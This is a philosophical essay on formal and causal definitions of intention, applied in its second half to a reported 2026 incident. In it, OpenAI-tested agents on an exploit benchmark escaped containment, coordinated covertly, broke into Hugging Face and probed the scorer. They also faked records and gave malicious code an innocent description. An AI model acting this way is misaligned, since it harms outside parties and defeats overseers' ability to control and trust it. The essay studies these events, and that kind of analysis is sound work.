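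*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of commitment. The patient has a *persistent goal* if she believes that something is not yet true, has chosen worlds where it later becomes true, and will not give up the goal before she believes either that she has achieved it or that she never can. She intends to do something if she has a persistent goal of having done it. According to the paper, agents under this definition need not intend every side effect they foresee.

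Suppose the dentist tells the patient about a new anaesthetic, and she stops believing that the filling will hurt. She can now choose worlds with a painless filling, so she gives up the pain as a goal. She does this even though she has not felt the pain and knows she could still have it by refusing the injection. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, unlike the filling, which she still wants and will keep trying to get.

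### Where persistence fails

This solution works only if the patient stops believing that the filling will hurt. Suppose nobody offers her an anaesthetic, and she keeps believing it until the filling does hurt. She then has the pain as a goal until she feels it, which is all that persistence requires, so by the definition she intends the pain. Her intentions on Monday would then depend on whether the dentist mentions an injection on Tuesday, which is strange. We could avoid this by asking what she would do if she stopped believing that the filling would hurt, even if she never does.

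The persistence requirement also causes a problem for means. The patient plans to take the bus to the dentist, but gives up this goal when a neighbour offers her a lift. She has not taken the bus and still could, so the bus ride was not a persistent goal either. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an intention be relative to other beliefs and goals. The patient intends to take the bus as long as she wants the filling and believes the bus is the way to get there.

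This is sensible, but the same description seems to fit the pain. The patient has the pain as a goal as long as she wants the filling and believes that it will hurt. The important difference is that the bus helps her get the filling and the pain does not, but the definition of a persistent goal does not mention whether one thing helps bring about another.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff give belief, desire and intention (BDI) equal status, instead of defining intention in terms of the other two. The patient has separate sets of worlds for her beliefs, her goals and her intentions. Each world she believes possible must have a counterpart among her goals, but her goals can also include worlds that match nothing she believes possible, such as one with a painless filling. The same is true of her intentions. She can therefore be certain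 all her life that fillings hurt, and still intend to have one without intending the pain.

This removes the need for her to change her mind, but it permits too much. She also believes she must open her mouth to have the filling, and by the same reasoning she can intend the filling without intending to open her mouth. Someone who uses this logic has to add a separate rule about means.

The patient still intends everything that follows *logically* from what she intends. If she intends that a dentist fill her tooth, she also intends that there be a dentist. *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* treats logical consequences as a separate puzzle from consequences that a person only believes will follow.

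### Burning down the garage

The causal approach starts from the effects of the agent's actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does.

Their basic test is whether another action would have been just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. With Duff's test, we instead imagine that the outcome does not happen and ask whether the agent has failed.

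The test builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which uses a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. In Bob's case, one variable records whether he lights the fire, another whether the insurer pays, and a third whether the car survives. To guarantee the payment, we replace the rule that makes it depend on the fire with the fixed value "paid". The payment still has its usual effects, but fixing it doesn't change its causes. The model also needs probabilities to represent what Bob believes, and a number for each possible outcome, its *utility*, to represent how much he wants it.

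The test can identify means because guaranteeing a means also brings about its effects. Ward and colleagues imagine a coffee-fetching robot that has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so the robot intends each of them. Because the definition covers means, it interests AI safety researchers, who worry that a system with a harmless goal might adopt dangerous means.

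Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. In their model of the fire, the damage to Alice's car is not on such a path. An outcome can be on such a path, however, without being intended. If Bob were sorry about the car, the damage would affect his utility, but he still would not intend it.

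### Ten points for the goal

Suppose an agent can choose between two acts. Act A is sure to reach a goal worth 10, but does damage that the agent values at −2, so A is worth 8. Act B does no damage but has only a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal, so B is worth 6. The agent chooses A.

If we guarantee the goal under B, B is worth 10, more than A's 8, so the agent would choose B. It therefore intends the goal. If we guarantee the damage under B instead, B is worth 6 − 2 = 4. The agent would still choose A, so it does not intend the damage.

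In general, the agent intends an outcome O if

value of A ≤ value of B with O fixed as it would be under A.

Adding something unwelcome to B can only make B worse. So, as the strict view implies, the agent does not intend a side effect that it dislikes and that leads to nothing it wants, however certain the side effect is.

The basic test needs one correction, because people often have several reasons for what they do. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6, so giving is worth 6. If we guarantee one benefit whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth 4, so she still gives. The basic test therefore implies that she intends none of the three. But if we guarantee any two, keeping the money is worth 8, so she keeps it.

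Under both definitions, an outcome is therefore intended if it belongs to a *smallest* set of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to a pair that forms such a set, so the woman intends all of them. She does not intend to be signed up for the charity's newsletter, because adding the newsletter never makes a difference. In the damage example, guaranteeing both the goal and the damage would make B worth 8, the same as A, but the goal is enough by itself, so the damage does not belong to a smallest set.

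### A welcome bonus

The test is less convincing when the side effect is welcome. If a bonus worth 2 replaces the damage, A is worth 12. B is worth 10 if we guarantee only the goal and 8 if we guarantee only the bonus, so the agent would give up A only if we guaranteed both. Under the test, the agent therefore intends both, although it would have chosen A without the bonus, when A was worth 10 and B was worth 6.

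The test likewise implies that the marathon runner who is sick of her old shoes intends to wear them out, if we give the race and the worn shoes the values in this example.

The result also depends on how much effort A takes, which seems irrelevant. Suppose the effort lowers A's value by 3, to 9. Guaranteeing the goal alone now makes B good enough, so the agent no longer counts as intending the bonus, even though its attitude to the bonus has not changed.

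One defence of the test is that an agent who would achieve the goal without acting, and could do A without effort, would still do A to get the bonus. This makes the bonus a reason to do A. But a person can have a reason to do something without acting for that reason. Bratman would ask whether the runner would drag her feet to wear out her shoes if they were lasting too well. If she would not, it is hard to see why we should say she intends to ruin them.

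Now suppose the bonus determines which act the agent chooses. Both acts are sure to reach the goal, but A also brings the bonus, worth 2, and takes extra effort, which subtracts 1 from its value. A is worth 11 and B is worth 10, so the agent chooses A. Without the bonus, A would be worth 9 and the agent would choose B.

| Side effect of A | Value of A | Value of B | B with the goal guaranteed | B with the side effect guaranteed | What the agent intends |
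|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of −2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 | The goal |
| Bonus of 2 that does not tip the choice | 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 | The goal and the bonus |
| Bonus of 2 that tips the choice | 11 | 10 | 10 | 12 | The bonus |

It seems right that the agent intends a bonus that decides its choice, since the bonus is why it takes the extra trouble. But the test also implies that the agent does not intend the goal, which is worth five times as much. This makes sense only if we are asking why the agent chose A *rather than B*, since both acts reach the goal. Peet's contrastive intentions work similarly. If we compare A with doing nothing, the agent intends both the goal and the bonus.

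### Which alternatives count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner know that what counts as intended depends on which alternatives we compare an action with, and they let the person applying the definition choose them. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend, though he could have taken another that pays the same and would please his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If everyone expected him to take the other job and we compare his choice with that, he intends only to impress her.

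In a more troubling example, a man can either save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or save George, which will not. He saves George. If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but does not intend to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want to say that he intends both, so they suggest also comparing his choice with saving Tom and Jim, which society sees as the moral choice.

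Their conclusion about the shoes is plausible, but their reason for it makes the definition of intention depend on a moral judgment. This risks the same circularity that Knobe's results raised for double effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could avoid it by comparing his act with every option he seriously considered, regardless of what society thinks of those options. If he never thought of saving Tom and Jim, it is doubtful that he was trying to protect his shoes.

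### One variable or two?

The choice of variables also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a version of the tram case in which the side track loops back to the main track. A man is standing on the loop, and hitting him is the only thing that will stop the tram before it reaches the five. A bystander pulls the lever.

If the model has one variable for the tram hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends the tram to hit him but does not intend him to die. But if the model has only a variable for his death, and his death stops the tram, the bystander intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the tram hitting the man without killing him.

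This is the closeness problem again. The potholers can say that they intended only to blow the man into small pieces if their model has separate variables for the pieces and the death. The mathematics does not show whether the model should separate them. An artificial agent may be easier to judge, because it might be possible to find out which variables it actually uses.

The definition can even fail to count an end as intended. Suppose a student assigns a value of 10 to good grades, 10 to a job and −1 to studying, and good grades will get her the job. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and she would stop studying, so the grades alone form a smallest set. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job, although it accounts for half of what she hopes to gain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner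 correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. It would be better if a definition of intention did not need such an addition.

### Blame without intention

Bob cannot excuse himself by showing that he passes the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, as a number from 0 to 1 that does not depend on intention. To compare an act with an alternative, they calculate

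(probability of the harm if he acts − probability of the harm if he does the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ *N*,

and count a negative difference in either bracketed comparison as zero. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes costs less of an excuse. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

The fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, and the car is safe if Bob leaves his garage alone, so the first part is 1. Leaving it alone takes no effort and puts him in no danger, so the second part is also 1. Bob is therefore fully blameworthy for a result he did not intend. By contrast, a man who let a stranger die may get a score near 0 if the only way to save the stranger was to give up his own life.

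Unlike blame, praise depends on intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, and a person deserves praise for a good result only if he intended it. Knobe's chairman would therefore deserve blame for harming the environment but no praise for helping it. This broadly fits what Knobe's participants said about blame and praise, and it does not require the chairman to have harmed the environment intentionally.

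### Ashton's indirect intention

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, wants the definition of intention to cover some side effects. He applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test to the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to the bomber, going shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. If the payout were guaranteed whatever he did, he would go shopping, but if only the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb. So he intends the payout but not the deaths. Ashton accepts this as an account of direct intention, but thinks the law also needs indirect intention.

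On his definition, an agent who directly intends one result by an act *indirectly* intends another if either of these probabilities is above a threshold *C*:

- the probability of the other result, given the act
- the probability of the other result, given the act *and* the result that the agent directly intends

The second probability, which Ashton takes from the Law Commission's proposed definition, covers the unreliable bomb. The bomb may have only a 1.5% chance of exploding, but the deaths are certain if the bomber gets his payout. Ashton also excludes the opposite of a result the agent directly intends, so a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient does not indirectly intend the patient's death.

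Ashton requires only that *C* lie between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives something like virtual certainty, while a lower value is closer to Bentham's standard of likelihood. The definition also includes trivial results, such as the bomber indirectly intending not to go shopping, which Ashton finds slightly strange but unimportant. Sidgwick's definition similarly included the footprints in the snow.

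In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton wants such a definition for machines because algorithms that learn how to behave might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though no programmer told them to. He thinks they are more likely to cause such harm as a side effect than to aim at it, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense. A designer who prevents an algorithm only from directly intending harm would therefore miss the more likely danger.

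Indirect intention may also be easier to establish. Ashton's formula does not use the agent's utilities, so a court does not need to know how much the algorithm values each result. With the first probability, the court also does not need to identify the algorithm's aim. A designer could use the same calculation in advance to reject any plan that would almost certainly cause a forbidden result.

However, the definition relies on what the algorithm itself predicts. Ashton points out that investigators can look inside an algorithm, unlike a defendant's head. But some algorithms learn which actions tend to earn a reward without explicitly predicting the results. If an algorithm has never represented Alice's car, it has no estimate of the danger to the car to compare with *C*. A court would then have to consider what the algorithm or its designer *should* have foreseen, which is a question about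 negligence.

Ashton also says that a person who goes to the dentist indirectly intends the pain. This need not contradict Cohen and Levesque, who want to avoid concluding that the patient is committed to the pain as she is to the filling. She can directly intend only the filling and still go to the dentist knowing it will hurt.

But part of Ashton's definition of direct intention undermines this distinction. He says that an agent directly intends a foreseeable result if it aims at the result, or if it could have done something less likely to cause it. If we take the second condition literally, the patient directly intends the pain, because he could have stayed at home, and the bomber directly intends the deaths, because he could have abandoned his plan. Ashton defends the condition by saying that courts have to infer a person's aim from what he chose to do. That is a good reason to treat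 the choice as evidence of an aim, but it doesn't justify saying that an agent directly intends a result it didn't aim at.

### A coin and a banana

Applying the causal test directly requires knowing what an agent believes and values, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test of behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. A change is evidence that the agent intended the outcome.

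They prove that the two tests agree if the agent always does what is best for itself, however the observer changes its situation, and adapts its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. These conditions are demanding, because a clumsy or inconsistent agent might change its behaviour for no reason or fail to change it when it should.

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, although its training had rewarded it for doing so. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin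 was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

The first conclusion needs a qualification, which the researchers partly supply. The agent might have had several reasons for running right, as the woman had for giving to charity. To rule this out, the researchers would have to guarantee the coin together with every other combination of outcomes, which is not feasible. The experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. This is still useful evidence, because the two agents might have looked the same on the original levels.

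They then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" once, and it began to hint at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana at the start, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. So it apparently intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to bring up monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This suggests that the test can also identify an intended means.

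In another demonstration, a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him get help.

This is a plausible interpretation, but not the only one. The researchers guaranteed that an ambulance would come by adding a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence may also have changed which advice was best. The banana game is better evidence because the apple provides a comparison. Each demonstration is a single conversation, so none of them shows how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

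Ward and colleagues give an example where their test seems to go wrong. When a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, it did so, but it refused the same request when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach him to make explosives.

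GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user named it, just as Oedipus did not recognise his father. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In the second case, Ward and colleagues say, it may have intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

That does not follow from the second explanation. If GPT-4 translated the text only to be helpful, and knew what the user would learn from it, the user's knowledge of explosives could still have been a foreseen side effect. To test this, the researchers would need to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4 without changing what GPT-4 understood or how it weighed the request, which they could not do by adding a sentence to the prompt.

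## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: attributing intentions to AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a language model that can run commands on a computer and work at a task for hours or days. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so investigators had to work out what they were trying to do.

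The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

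OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

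### The answers or the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. OpenAI's technical report still says they were looking for solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the *scorer* (the program that marks the test) worked.

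METR's best evidence is that the agents already had the flags. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) says the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. Some even warned newcomers not to look at their flags, because they thought seeing a flag too early made it impossible to pass. An agent that only wanted its flag would have no reason to avoid looking at it.

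The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records. OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so they could have passed by handing in the flags. The break-in was unnecessary, but it was still a means because the agents expected it to help them pass.

METR also used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 attackers, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. OpenAI's account may therefore be right about some agents, but it does not explain why others avoided their own flags.

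### Sorting the results

If METR is right, the agents wanted access to Hugging Face in order to learn about the scorer, and wanted to learn about the scorer in order to pass. The table uses this assumption to sort some results of the break-in.

| Result | Role in the agents' plan | Strict view | Broad view | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passing score | End | Intended | Intended | Whether the agents stop once they learn that they have passed |
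| Learning how the scorer works | Means | Intended | Intended | Whether they lose interest in Hugging Face if someone gives them the scorer's code |
| Access to Hugging Face's systems | Means | Intended | Intended | Whether they look for another way in when one closes |
| Acting without permission | Side effect | Not intended | Intended by agents that knew | Whether they would use permission if they had it |
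| Extra work for Hugging Face's staff | Side effect | Not intended | Intended by agents that foresaw it | Whether any agent considered it |

Even the agents' goal is uncertain. Some agents gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn something. Other agents urged one of them, which still had a very large budget, to end its run early as an experiment on the scorer. That agent reasoned that, because it had seen its flag, its chances might already be close to zero, and that the sacrifice was rational. Its failure would then be a side effect it accepted, as Eleazar accepted his death under the elephant.

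This agent may have wanted the others to succeed, or it may have taken their requests as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings. An agent that still hoped to pass would be a better test of whether agents cared about their own scores. METR describes such an agent, which prepared a similar experiment but removed it minutes before finishing because the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own task.

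The agents' lack of permission raises a version of the closeness problem. METR found that many of them knew the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the practice target, not Hugging Face's systems. Another admitted this but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

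On the strict view, these agents intended to get in but did not intend to get in *without permission*, since getting in with permission would have suited them just as well. Some had asked the owners of private datasets for access, although at least one planned to ask from a stolen account. As an excuse, this is as unattractive as the gunman's claim that he intended to kill a mammal but not a human being.

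English law avoids the problem when the hacker is a person. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he uses a computer with intent to gain access to data and *knows* that the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor has to prove that the hacker was trying to get in, but not that he wanted to do so without permission.

### Harm that an agent considers and harm that it does not

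One agent noticed that a credential it had found would let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided not to, on ethical grounds, but continued with the attack. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from an account the agents had broken into. It asked the group first and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

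These agents recognized a possible harm and changed their plans to avoid it, which is good evidence that the harm was not one of their aims. Such restraint was rare. More often, an agent that raised an ethical doubt joined the attack anyway. If such an agent expected some harm to Hugging Face and carried on to get a better score, it would be like Anscombe's worker, who knows about the poison and keeps pumping. The broad and strict views disagree about whether it would have intended that harm.

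Both sides of the dispute agree about harm that an agent never considered. Some agents set up alarms to report when the scorer read their flags, then set off the alarms by accident. One realised that it had caused confusion and decided to explain the mistake to the others at once. The agent had not foreseen the confusion, so neither side would say it had intended it.

A more serious example comes from the week before the break-in, when agents used an internal OpenAI service so heavily that it stopped working. If no agent expected this, no agent indirectly intended it, even if an engineer could easily have predicted it. We might still call the agents careless, or blame OpenAI for not limiting their use of the service.

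We also have to ask the question about each agent separately. If one agent recognised that an action might damage Hugging Face's machines, it doesn't follow that the other 700 foresaw this, unless the first agent told them. We can't treat an agent's written reasoning as a complete list of what it foresaw, because a model may represent something without writing it down.

### What the written reasoning shows

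Modern language models usually write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they act. METR based most of its claims about the agents' motives on these passages. If the passages do not reflect what drives a model's behaviour, the agents' stated reasons could be misleading even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions to see whether models' written reasoning would disclose them. When a hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the settings the cheating was mentioned in their reasoning in under 2% of cases.

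Later in 2025, METR published a more optimistic study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which used hints that were harder to exploit, so models had to work through them in writing. Their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year. A model can leave out an influence that requires no thought, but it has trouble hiding reasoning it needs to do the task.

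The agents' reasoning is fairly good evidence of their means, because breaking into a company over several days takes a great deal of planning and they had to work the means out. It is weaker evidence of their ends, because an agent can write that it is helping its peers even if it does not need that thought in order to act. It is weakest as evidence that an agent did *not* foresee a side effect. An agent may foresee a side effect without mentioning it because, as Bratman says of people, a side effect does not normally pose a problem that the agent has to solve.

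Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without writing down its plan. OpenAI says it tries to avoid this kind of training. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI found that the models were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR likewise found that agents wanted to alter the records of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. At least 7% of the records METR examined contained commands or results that an agent had faked, though all the examples it found were small tests.

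METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records because they were so long. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. The summaries may therefore make the agents' motives look better than they were.

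### Blocked routes and free gifts

How the agents responded to obstacles is evidence of their intentions that depends less on their own descriptions. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as automated visitors, they looked for other ways to connect, as we would expect if they intended to get in. This behavior does not show whether they intended access as a means or an end.

The behaviour of an agent that had organised much of the group's work is better evidence of intention. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if access mattered to it only as a means. But METR adds that the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have finished or run out of budget.

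Activity on the message board also fell sharply on 12 July, after the agents had found little of use about the scorer. Many runs, including those of the main organisers, had stopped at the same moment that night, probably because something outside the agents had ended them. The drop therefore does not show that the agents gave up because the attack had not helped them.

The July incident also included an accidental version of the causal-model test, in which the guaranteed outcome was having the flags. The agents carried on after they had the flags. As with the agent that ran past the coin, this rules out only the simplest account, which here is that the agents wanted the flags and nothing more. They might still have wanted the flags as part of a larger plan, and METR thinks they did.

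Researchers could test METR's account in a simulated network that includes an imitation of Hugging Face. They could tell some agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag, give others the scorer's code, and give a comparison group useless code of the same length. If METR is right, the agents in the first two groups should mostly leave the imitation Hugging Face alone. A fourth group could receive worked solutions to tasks that are difficult but possible. If these agents also left it alone, that would support OpenAI's account.

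METR could not try this on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it ran only about 5% of the attackers. As with the request about explosives, telling an agent about the scorer might change how it understands the whole task.

The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it. OpenAI has done some of this, and found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the main model and that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent, which had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to reach the original and copied it for full reward. This helps explain where the agents' persistence came from, but knowing what training rewarded does not settle what an agent aims at. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins,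 yet when the coin was moved it often ran past it to the end of the level.

### Do AI agents have intentions at all?

So far, this discussion has treated the agents as though they could intend things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this approach in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that we can predict some systems by assuming that they have beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. If this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, Dennett held, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He often used chess computers as an example, because the best way to beat one is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

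The strategy works quite well on the agents in July. If we assume that they wanted a flag the scorer would accept, and believed it would check their records, we can predict that they would warn each other not to look at the flags. We could not predict this by assuming that they simply wanted the flags. The assumption about motive therefore affects what we predict, and the evidence can count against it.

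Other accounts, such as Bratman's and Cohen and Levesque's, also require commitment. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply a similar requirement to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They ask whether the models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on those representations. They think the models meet the criteria of the main theories of representation, but that the evidence for the dispositions is inconclusive.

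The July agents provide more evidence about action than a chatbot does, because they took on jobs and passed their notes to successors. One promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail, tried to delay for two hours, and then apparently decided to keep its promise when another agent insisted. This looks like a commitment, but METR is not certain that the agent ran the experiment, and a model might produce the language of promising without the commitment that normally goes with it.

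The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks we should be more careful. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot as playing a character. Saying what the character wants is often the most convenient way to describe what happens, but we need not conclude that the model itself wants anything. On this view, when an agent discovered the message board and wrote "OH MY GOD!", it was producing what an excited character would say.

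Shanahan and his colleagues think that role play can do harm. If a system has the tools to attack a company and plays a character who does so, it really does attack the company. Someone who wants to predict or stop the agents can therefore use the table of means and side effects, whichever of the three accounts they accept. The accounts differ more over whether the agents deserve blame.

They also differ over side effects. We can learn a good deal about what an agent directly intends by watching what it pursues and how it adjusts. But an agent that foresees a side effect and does not care may behave exactly like one that never thought of it. Dennett's approach gives us little basis for telling these two agents apart unless we can find a situation where they would act differently. So we need better evidence of belief to say that an AI agent indirectly intends something than to say that it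 directly intends it. People's willingness to say that a robot "knew" about pollution is not such evidence.

### What OpenAI foresaw

OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tasks. METR's account suggests that the break-in was a means for the agents. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI is describing its own intentions. It would still have got its measurements if every agent had stayed inside the test environment, so by Duff's test it did not directly intend the break-in.

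Whether anyone at OpenAI indirectly intended the break-in depends on what they foresaw. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI's own report, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents taking ExploitGym, but the person on call advised that they did not need to stop the test. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff repaired the flaw responsible, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

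This looks more like a failure to appreciate a risk than acceptance of a result that was certain to follow. The staff who restarted the tests had just fixed the problem they knew about. OpenAI also says that the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If so, perhaps no one foresaw the result, even though someone with all the company's records could have predicted it.

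### A foreseen rate of harm

In future, a developer will find it harder to say that it did not foresee such an attack. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the company's public products. A developer with a figure like this may know that any one run is very unlikely to cause harm, but that a large number of runs almost certainly will.

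Suppose each run has a probability *p* of breaking into someone else's system, and the developer launches *n* runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the chance of a break-in on each run, *p*, is one in 10,000, then over 50,000 runs the chance of at least one break-in is about 99.3%, and the developer should expect about five. The runs may not be independent, since agents that found a way out in July told the others, so the real risk could be worse.

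On the strict view, the developer does not intend the break-ins, however many it expects. On the broad view, the answer seems to depend on whether we count each launch as a separate act or all the launches as one. The developer does not foresee harm as even likely from any single launch, but considering each one separately is a version of what Bratman calls Divide and Ignore. The developer decided to launch 50,000 runs, so we should ask what it expected from all of them. It foresees almost with certainty that *someone* will suffer a break-in, although it cannot say who, and Sidgwick would say that it intends this.

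By the same reasoning, someone who builds one of Anscombe's roads intends the deaths he predicts, just as the insurance bomber does. To distinguish the two, we then have to ask whether each had a good enough reason and took reasonable care to prevent the deaths. These seem to be the right questions for the AI developer too, and we can ask them without first deciding whether it indirectly intends the break-ins. A developer that could cut the rate a hundredfold at little cost, and chose not to, would struggle to justify that choice whether or not it intended the break-ins.

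### Looking for a guilty mind

In England and Wales, a court cannot convict an AI system of a crime, because the law does not treat it as a person. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that where a crime requires knowledge or intent, the court must find it in a person involved with the system. A court can usually convict a company only if it can attribute to the company the actions and state of mind of a relevant human being. This matters if one employee saw the message board, another saw the security alert, and neither knew what the other had seen.

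The paper's example is a company that uses an AI system to write to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade people to invest, and sends them without anyone checking. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to persuade someone to invest. But the company did not know that it was making any particular false statement. To show that the company was reckless, a prosecutor would have to prove that it was aware of the risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. This might be difficult if the system had seemed reliable in testing.

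If the company has measured that one message in every thousand is false, it still cannot identify the false ones, but it can hardly claim that it was unaware of the risk. The question would then be whether taking the risk was reasonable. In its homicide review, the Law Commission lists intention, recklessness and negligence in descending order of culpability. A developer that foresees a rate of harm and accepts it without a good reason fits most naturally under recklessness. English law would normally require virtual certainty before treating the developer as intending the harm, and a court would have to decide whether near-certainty of harm across a whole programme of runs is enough.

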